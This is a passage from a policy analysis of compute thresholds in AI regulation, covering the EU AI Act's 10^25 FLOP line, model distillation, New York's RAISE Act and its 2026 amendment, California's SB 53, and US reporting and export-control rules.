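The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. A provider that has done this check will have a compute figure, and the AI Office needs some way to test that figure.

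Erben and colleagues divide this into two tasks: checking the amounts companies declare and finding training runs they do not declare. The methods they discuss include comparing different ways of measuring the same run, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

The Commission's annex, like the Forum's guidance, offers one method based on the model's design and one based on the hardware. Its hardware formula is:

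C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the average share of that speed they achieved. The Forum's hardware method leaves out U, so it puts DeepSeek-V3 above the threshold. With U included, the two methods should give similar results.

The student in the worked example took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, calculated from its design. An H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips achieved 40% of that, the run would have taken about 1.9 million GPU-hours, or 20 days on 4,000 chips. A company that declared 5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would have used about three times as many GPU-hours as its declared training could explain. It would then have to falsify its hardware records too, or claim that its chips had run very inefficiently. If it rented the chips, the cloud company's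 bills would provide an independent check.

This works less well for synthetic data. Chips usually achieve a smaller share of their peak speed when generating text than when training, and the share depends heavily on the setup. Generating the teacher's 10 trillion tokens would take 3.7 million H100-hours at 30% of peak and 11 million at 10%. A declared number of hours could therefore correspond to a wide range of token counts. Monitoring a cluster shows that the chips were busy, but not whether the text went to customers or into a training set.

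When the teacher belongs to another company, only that company has the hardware records for generating the teacher's outputs. If it sells its models in the EU, the AI Office could ask it for the compute per token, but the Office would first have to know about the distillation. If the student's developer used false accounts, the Office would depend on complaints from the teacher's provider or on people inside the student's company to find out. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool.

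## Whether the EU's 10^25 line still picks out the most capable models

Accurate compute figures help the AI Office only if they separate the most capable models from the rest. There is now evidence that the 10^25 FLOP threshold covers some models that are no longer advanced and leaves out some capable models that took little compute to train.

### Models above the threshold

Epoch AI's most recent list, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, has 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Another 22 are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI can't rule out that they exceed it. The list runs from Inflection-2, at almost exactly 10^25, to xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. GPT-4, which came out in early 2023, still exceeds the threshold, though it is now too far behind the best models to have "high-impact capabilities" in the Act's sense.

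Epoch AI rates nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer publishes too little to calculate the compute, Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the threshold, although training it took 7.9 × 10^24. The method would also tend to overestimate a distilled model's compute, because the model's scores partly reflect the teacher's training. Estimates based on benchmark scores can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because they assume that it does.

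Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. There were 33 such models in mid-2025, so developers would have to add about 20 a year to reach the bottom of that range and about 78 a year to reach the top. Epoch AI's list ends too early to show which rate is closer to the actual one.

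To make the forecast, Kumar and Manning projected that total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release, and divided that amount among models of different sizes in the same way as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If that pattern holds, the number of new models near the largest stays fairly steady each year, while the number above any fixed threshold grows faster and faster.

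| Threshold | Models in mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 165 by the end of 2028 (range 103 to 306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2, and perhaps more without figures | About 30 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80), and 81 by the end of 2028 (45 to 148) |
| A tenth of the largest training run | At least 6 | 14 to 16 new models a year (6 to 35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives the 2027 forecast and also projects more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030. The other forecasts are from Kumar and Manning.

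These figures are not the number of models with extra duties under the AI Act. Kumar and Manning point out that the Act doesn't apply to models available only outside the EU, and that the rules might discourage some companies from releasing models in the EU. But their forecasts leave out companies that modify other developers' models. Their data also come from a list of notable models that omits many smaller ones, so the forecasts become less complete as a threshold falls further behind the largest training runs.

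The 10^25 threshold has quickly fallen behind the largest training runs. Epoch AI (2026) calculates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold that EU negotiators agreed on that December. Three more years of fivefold growth would bring the largest runs to about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 600 times the threshold. A model just above 10^25 would then be small by leading developers' standards, though it could still cause harm.

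### Capable models below the threshold

The best-documented case is still DeepSeek-V3, which beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks with about a twelfth of the compute. Small distilled models can be much further below the threshold. One of them, the 9-billion-parameter web agent from 2026, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at using websites. A model of that size would need about 185 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, five times the 36 trillion in the Commission's example. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took more than 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The web agent's win covers only one kind of task, and the larger models would probably still do better on many others.

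Mixture-of-experts models can be quite large without crossing the threshold. On 36 trillion tokens the limit is:

10^25 / (6 × 36 × 10^12) ≈ 46 billion active parameters

DeepSeek-V3, which activates 37 billion parameters per token, probably stayed below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, as did OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Training gpt-oss took 2.1 million GPU-hours, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

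Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because they are small. But OpenAI is already subject to the stricter rules because of its larger models.

It is harder to tell whether the Chinese open-weight models of 2026 exceed the threshold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security patches that had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranks GLM 5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking, about level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Neither result includes a figure for training compute. Epoch AI lists two of Zhipu's older models, GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus, at 1.2 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25, so GLM 5.3 may well exceed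 the threshold. It could also be below it if Zhipu used few active parameters and relied heavily on data from other models.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether the line still picks out the most capable models. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that no company has disclosed the training compute of any of the leading models, and that almost all of those from the past year lack even a rough outside estimate. Existing estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30, so a model estimated at 10^26 FLOP could be on either side of the EU threshold. Ritchie notes that companies have to know their own figures for regulatory reporting, so the AI Office can check how well the threshold works much better than the public can.

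### Why compute predicts capability less well

Even Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. One reason is that better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this decline as faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

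These are the costs of using a model, so they don't directly measure training compute. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall, since Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar rises by about 49% a year. Much of the rest probably comes from small models that can now do what only large ones could before, and distillation is one of the main ways to make them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) after pre-training also adds a lot of ability for relatively few operations. The EU counts those operations, so a developer can't use RL to avoid the threshold altogether. But two models with the same total can now differ greatly in ability, depending on how much of it went to RL and how well the RL worked. Epoch AI does not infer the compute of reasoning models such as o1 from their benchmark scores, because the usual relationship between compute and scores may not hold for them.

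In early 2025, the threshold seemed at risk of losing its basis entirely. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cited reports that the leading companies were gaining less from larger pre-training runs, and argued that, if so, Article 51 might miss the source of new capabilities. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released a month later, seemed to confirm the reports. Many people found it disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

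Later that year Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still the more capable of the two, so a compute threshold set between them would have covered only the weaker model.

Pre-training still matters, however. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI reported how well its base models predict unseen text from the company's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used this data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss, a measure of prediction error, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

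The cause of this matters for the threshold. If OpenAI used far more compute, compute still predicts progress, and the new models are far above 10^25. If it found better methods, other developers may eventually match these models with much less compute. Ritchie argues that outsiders can't tell how much of AI progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods as long as companies keep their training compute secret.

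The EU doesn't count the compute a model uses to answer questions. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers. Ansari offers this as an illustration and reports no experiment to support it. The gain can be much smaller. Longer reasoning raised the s1 model's AIME score by less than seven percentage points.

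### Reasons to raise the threshold and to lower it

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant changes. Better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because more companies can then afford 10^25 operations.

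If 10^25 was the right figure in December 2023, the threshold would have had to rise roughly fivefold a year to stay equally close to the largest training runs, but fall about 2.7-fold a year to keep covering the same level of ability. The second figure is Amodei's fourfold yearly fall in cost, adjusted for cheaper chips.

| Aim | Change each year | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay equally close to the largest training runs | Multiply by 5 | About 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP |
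| Cover the same level of ability | Divide by 2.7 | About 5 × 10^23 FLOP |

The results differ by a factor of about 2,500, and neither would be practical. A threshold of 5 × 10^23 would cover a large share of the at least 324 models above 10^23 that Epoch AI already knew of in May 2025. The Commission's model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A threshold of 1.25 × 10^27 would exclude every model with a compute figure in Epoch AI's list.

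The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues' goal of finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models also supports raising it. They think a fixed level of ability becomes harder to track as algorithms improve, and they propose that regulators and expert groups regularly review the threshold to keep it effective.

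A threshold of 10^26 would have suited that goal in 2026, but not for long. Epoch AI projected about ten notable models above it by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies that by the end of 2028 it would cover more than twice as many models as Epoch AI's list now has above 10^25. The Commission would need to raise the threshold again every year or two.

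Raising the threshold also makes it more likely to miss capable models, because compute is only loosely related to capability. This matters little for the leading companies at 10^25, since their best models are far above that threshold, but it matters much more when the threshold is closer to the compute those models use. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were each trained with between 3 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded both, although each was among the best models of its time.

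Kumar and Manning also examine a threshold that moves automatically, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This would keep the number of models manageable without repeated changes to the law. When Grok-3 was the largest, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Six of the models with figures on Epoch AI's list exceed that, including Gemini Ultra from 2023. If OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% more compute than GPT-4o, it would probably have been just below the threshold, at up to about 4.2 × 10^25.

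The estimates are too rough to rely on for such a small difference. But the example points to a problem with a moving threshold. When one company trains a much larger model, its competitors' models can drop out of the stricter rules without becoming any safer. Developers would also find it harder to estimate before training whether they will cross the threshold, because they can't know how large a competitor's next run will be. A fixed figure with scheduled reviews avoids both problems, if the Commission carries out the reviews.

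A higher threshold would be easier to defend if the Commission also used its power to designate capable models below it. The Commission would need criteria for choosing those models and staff to apply the criteria.

### Where reform stands

The Commission has been considering a change since at least July 2025, when *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission would brief EU governments on its plans that September. France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The French developer Mistral would obviously benefit, since Epoch AI puts Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25.

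Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has often warned about the technology's risks, also supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

In early 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether that ruled out new criteria in 2026. These are probably the criteria for designating models below the threshold. If so, the order of priorities is awkward, because a higher threshold would leave more models to be dealt with by designation and make the criteria more important.

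By April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. He described the issue as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies.

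The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*) amends Articles 50 and 56 but leaves Article 51, which sets the 10^25 threshold, unchanged. It also leaves unchanged Annex XIII, which contains the criteria for designation. It requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources. The Commission keeps its power to change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation.

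The Commission does not appear to have adopted such an act, and the threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026. Once it adopts one, the European Parliament and the Council of member states have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. An act adopted in December would therefore take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, unless both institutions agreed sooner not to object.

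## New York's distillation clause and the move to revenue thresholds

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its definition of a frontier model included models distilled from the largest ones and set a separate, much lower threshold for them. An amendment removed that clause in March 2026, and New York now uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California.

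### What the clause covered

The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The definition also covers a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of that size, if the compute cost more than $5 million.

New York's act defines knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". It defines compute cost as the cost of the final training run at average US cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assesses it. Using published prices avoids arguments about what a company with its own chips paid. But the act doesn't define "final training run", so it is unclear whether the term would cover all three stages of DeepSeek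 V3's training or only the last, which cost about $10,000.

When the New York State Senate received the bill in March 2025, its distillation clause had no minimum cost. An early Senate draft put the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer. Without a minimum in the distillation clause, even a model like s1, which took seven GPU-hours to train, might have counted as a frontier model if it was distilled from one.

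$5 million pays for about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at V3's cost per operation, or about 7 × 10^24 at Heim and Koessler's more optimistic price. The clause therefore set a threshold for student models 14 to 32 times lower than the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The student threshold would have risen over time, because a fixed sum buys more computation as chips improve.

The act's duties applied only to "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models. They had to publish a safety protocol, keep records of their tests and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

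### Applying it to three cases

The clause works best when a company distils its own frontier model. The company knows the teacher's cost, and that cost alone makes it a large developer. Whether the clause covers the student depends mainly on the $5 million minimum, which many students would not reach. Training the 30-billion-parameter student in the EU example took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $4.4 million at V3's cost per operation. The company could also distil in steps. The clause covers only students of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a smaller model distilled from a medium-sized student would arguably fall outside it.

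Suppose an outside firm pays for access to the same teacher and trains a student on its answers. The definition covers this case because it includes training on a larger model's outputs. But the firm probably can't find out whether the teacher took more than 10^26 operations or cost over $100 million. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Most other leading models have no public estimate. New York would also have to prove that the firm had used this teacher, and the teacher's company holds the account records that could prove it.

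The firm could dispute the definition as well. It might argue that a student that nearly matches its teacher only in maths does not have "similar" capabilities. If the teacher's size is secret, it is hard to prove that the student is smaller. Reinforcement learning from a teacher's grades, which Anthropic says DeepSeek set up with Claude, is probably not supervised learning.

If the firm starts from an open-weight model, the cost depends on whether the final training run includes the original developer's pretraining. Training Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 examples, as DeepSeek did, would cost about $3,000 at V3's cost per operation. Including Alibaba's pretraining would raise the total to about $5.7 million. The fees the firm paid for the teacher's answers would not count either way.

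For most outside firms, these questions would have made no difference. A firm whose only frontier model was a $6 million student would have been far below the $100 million in spending that made a company a large developer, a total that would have taken 17 such models to reach. Its student could be a frontier model without the firm having any duties under the act.

CSIS thinks legislators probably added the distillation clause because of DeepSeek-R1, which came out two months before the Senate bill. CSIS calls R1 a distilled model, but R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek then used its outputs to train distilled models. V3's reported training cost of $5.6 million is just above the clause's $5 million minimum, and would stay above it at any price over $1.79 per GPU-hour. Training R1 cost another $294,000, which is far below the minimum unless V3's training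 is counted too.

Neither model would have met the clause's other condition, so the clause would not have covered them even if DeepSeek prompted it. DeepSeek's disclosed teachers were its own models, and none is known to have come close to 10^26 FLOP. Even proof that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models would probably not have been enough, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took less than 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

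| Case | Main uncertainty | Duties under the June 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Company distils its own frontier model | Whether the student cost over $5 million | Yes, if it did |
| Outside firm distils through paid access | Who the teacher was, and whether the teacher qualifies | Only if the firm has also spent over $100 million on frontier models |
| DeepSeek-V3 or R1 | Whether any teacher was above 10^26 | Almost certainly none |

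### The 2026 amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes for the legislature to pass later. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes moved the act's effective date to 1 January 2027 from 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after the original text became law. The distillation clause may therefore technically have been in force for about a week.

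The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals and replaces the original article. The new text does not mention distillation. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the training cost. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

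A legal summary in the National Law Review does not reflect this change. It warns companies with more than $500 million in revenue that distilling a frontier model brings them under the act even if their own training cost much less. This combines the old distillation clause with the new revenue test, but the amended act contains only the revenue test.

CSIS suggests that legislators dropped the clause because they realised that naming one technique would miss small, powerful models made in other ways. That objection is sensible, but it may not be why they dropped the clause. The amendment replaced nearly the whole act with text close to California's SB 53, which never had a distillation clause. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, presents the change as an alignment of the two laws. It also reports that the amendment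 cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The amendment also removed two provisions that could have addressed distillation by placing duties on the teacher model's developer. The 2025 text required a large developer to describe how it would test whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Since some distilled models counted as frontier models, this requirement could have covered distillation. The 2025 text also made unauthorised use of a frontier model reportable if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A distillation campaign through thousands of fraudulent accounts might have qualified if the student model was likely to gain dangerous abilities. Under the amended act, unauthorised access is reportable only if it involves the model's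 parameters and leads to death or injury.

### What California and New York count now

Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the two laws define a frontier model in the same way. Both count the original training run and later modifications, which New York's text describes as "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't stay below 10^26 by stopping pre-training early and doing the rest of the training as reinforcement learning.

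Neither definition mentions a teacher's compute. If a company trains a student from scratch on a teacher's outputs, the student's own run is its original training run and the teacher is a separate model, so the natural reading is that the teacher's training does not count. If the company instead removes parts of the teacher's network and retrains the rest, the student looks much more like a modification of an earlier model, so the teacher's training probably does count.

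Generating the training data probably doesn't count either, because it is neither part of the student's training run nor a later modification. The European Commission does count generating private data, but not training a parent model. The difference rarely matters at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In the hypothetical example from the start, counting the data would bring the student to at most about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that threshold.

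A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer under New York's definition, which requires that the developer itself has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. New York has no equivalent of the EU's one-third test for modified models.

CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but some duties apply to every frontier developer.

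| Duty in both states | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Report regularly on risks from internal use | No | Yes |

The duty to report on internal use would cover a large company that trains a huge teacher, never releases it, and sells only the small students. The company would still have to report its assessments of catastrophic risks from using the teacher internally. The students would need no safety report, because they are not frontier models. California encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold, but New York's act does not.

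In both states, civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have duties in New York but wouldn't face the act's penalties for ignoring them. Few such companies are likely to exist, since that much compute costs roughly $160 million at V3's cost per operation, or $70 million at Heim and Koessler's.

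### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

Federal law had not displaced either act by early December 2026. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible funding restrictions for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state laws it considers burdensome, but neither the order nor the recommendation repeals a state law.

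The most relevant bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It defines a frontier model almost as the state laws do, and its definition does not include distillation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In December, the Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) still treated a federal standard as something the new Congress might pass. Meanwhile, Illinois enacted a similar law in July that requires independent audits (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*).

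### From the cost of a model to the size of a company

California had considered a cost threshold before New York did. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that cost at least $100 million in compute. It would also have covered some fine-tuned models that cost at least $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

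A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which covers only models above the same 10^26 threshold. The law is much lighter and does no more about small models. An earlier draft addressed them in part by requiring California's attorney general to send the legislature a proposal if the attorney general found that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The legislature would then have had to pass a new law before the state could regulate those developers as large ones. The final law left out this provision, which was weaker than the European Commission's power to designate a model directly.

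| Law or bill | Which models | Which developers have the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus some fine-tuned models | Developers of those models |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus students above $5 million | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
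| Michigan H.B. 4668, a bill | Above $5 million in compute | Over $100 million in compute costs in 12 months |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Above 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |

Revenue is much easier to establish than the cost of a training run. Companies already calculate it for tax and accounting purposes, and it doesn't depend on which GPU-hours belong to which model. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large group from avoiding the threshold by putting its models in a small subsidiary. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company's models can do. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing may have a very capable model. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would not solve this, because a company must meet the revenue test as well.

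In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This fits the comparison with banking law that Ball made in 2024, when he objected that compute thresholds give companies another reason to use less compute. A revenue threshold has less of this problem, since few companies would give up much revenue to avoid publishing a safety framework.

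SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are only partly entity-based. A company with $10 billion in revenue has no duties under either law until it trains a model above 10^26 operations, and its safety framework has to cover only models above that threshold. A fully entity-based law could apply the same safety process to everything the company builds, including small models distilled from large ones. Nobody would have to calculate the student model's compute or decide whether the student is a version of its teacher. This would work better than New York's original clause for a company that distils its own models.

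For an outside firm, a revenue threshold could work worse than a compute threshold, because a company with 50 employees and little revenue might distil a very capable model and publish its parameters. With foreign companies, the problem is enforcement. Many have plenty of revenue, and New York's act applies to models deployed or operating in the state, wherever their developers are, but collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets would be difficult.

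Defenders of rules for large developers can reply that dangerous abilities will probably appear first at the companies with the most money and chips. Erben and colleagues defend compute thresholds in the same way. Defenders can also point out that distilling a student model requires a teacher model. If the most capable teachers belong to large companies, a regulator could require those companies to watch for distillation and limit it, without having to find every student.

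This is a reasonable place to start, but the state laws don't require it. It would also only partly work. Anthropic had commercial reasons to stop distillation and still counted about 190 million exchanges in its September report. A company can't monitor distillation from an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Small firms with dangerous models would still need separate treatment, such as designation by the Commission.

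Michigan's bill would cover some cheaper models without requiring proof of which model they were distilled from. A model that cost more than $5 million in compute would be covered if the developer's models cost more than $100 million in total over the previous 12 months. CSIS suggests that the larger figure may be meant to count the experiments that precede a cheap final training run. That brings back the dispute over which research costs to count. A small outside firm would still fall below the $100 million threshold, so its models would not be covered.

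The existing laws leave some room for changes. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature before 1 January 2027. New York's act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. From 2028 the office must also report annually to the governor and legislative leaders, including any changes it recommends to the act. The office probably couldn't restore the distillation clause by itself, since the act fixes the definition of a frontier model, but it might be able to require large developers to report which models they used as teachers.

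## The 10^26 rule in US federal policy and chip export controls

The threshold of 10^26 operations in California's and New York's laws first appeared in an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The federal government has since dropped the threshold but still restricts exports of the chips that developers use for training.

A training threshold is based on the number of operations used to train one model, and it places duties on the model's developer. A chip limit is based on the hardware's speed, and it applies whether the buyer wants to train a huge model or distil a small one.

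### The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the order defined this term twice. The first definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second applied temporarily to the reporting duty, until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, and covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

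The two definitions treat distillation differently. A student model with 30 billion parameters and dangerous abilities could have met the first definition even if its training took little compute, but its developer would not have had to report it under the stopgap definition.

The order also required companies to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. The provisional threshold for clusters was a speed of 10^20 operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

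Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The government could bring the reports back without a new law. Toner testified to the Senate in April 2026 that existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act that Biden's order relied on, allow it to require companies to share information through secure channels.

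### The control on exporting model parameters

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the AI Diffusion Framework. It required a licence, with some exceptions, to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the control by citing the risk that advanced models would help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. BIS used training compute as a proxy for a model's performance, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

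Open-weight models were exempt, since anyone could already download them. Closed models trained with less compute than the most advanced open-weight model were also exempt. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says this let the threshold "float upwards". If a developer had released an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations would have become exempt. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post critical of the policy, quotes BIS's reasoning that nobody who wanted an advanced model for hostile purposes would bother to steal a closed one weaker than the best open one.

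That reason concerns models' ability, but the threshold moved with their training compute. DeepSeek's R1, released a week after the Framework took effect, was one of the strongest open-weight models in the world. It could not have moved the threshold, because it took about a twelfth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and even Llama's total of about 4 × 10^25 operations was too small to do so.

Under the Framework, a developer could also start from published parameters and add up to 10^25 operations, or up to 10% of the original training, without bringing the result under control. DeepSeek's distillation of Qwen2.5-32B took about 2 × 10^21 operations, a five-thousandth of the first allowance. Data-centre operators that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved in advance needed permission to train a controlled model outside a list of trusted countries, but they could fine-tune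 one without it if this took no more than 25% of the training operations. The control also covered parameters produced abroad on restricted American chips, and the BIS *AI Diffusion Rule* specified that this included models modified after their main training.

BIS's definition of "operations" included fine-tuning and any later training but not the collection and curation of training data, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The compute used by a teacher model to generate synthetic data for a student is not part of the student's training, so it most likely did not count. The European Commission does count it if the data is private.

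| Model | Did exporting its parameters need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Closed, above 10^26 operations | Yes, with exceptions |
| Closed, with less compute than the most advanced published model | No |
| Open-weight, whatever its compute | No |
| Published model with limited further training | No |
| Student below 10^26, distilled from a closed model above it | No, because the teacher's training was not part of the student's |

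The last row would have mattered little in practice, because the control covered the file that holds a model's parameters and was never meant to stop distillation. A company that sells access to a model keeps this file on its own servers and sends customers only the answers, which are all a distiller needs. The file still deserves its own protection. Toner describes parameters as the developers' most valuable property, because a thief who obtains them immediately has the whole model, while distillation supplies only training data for another model.

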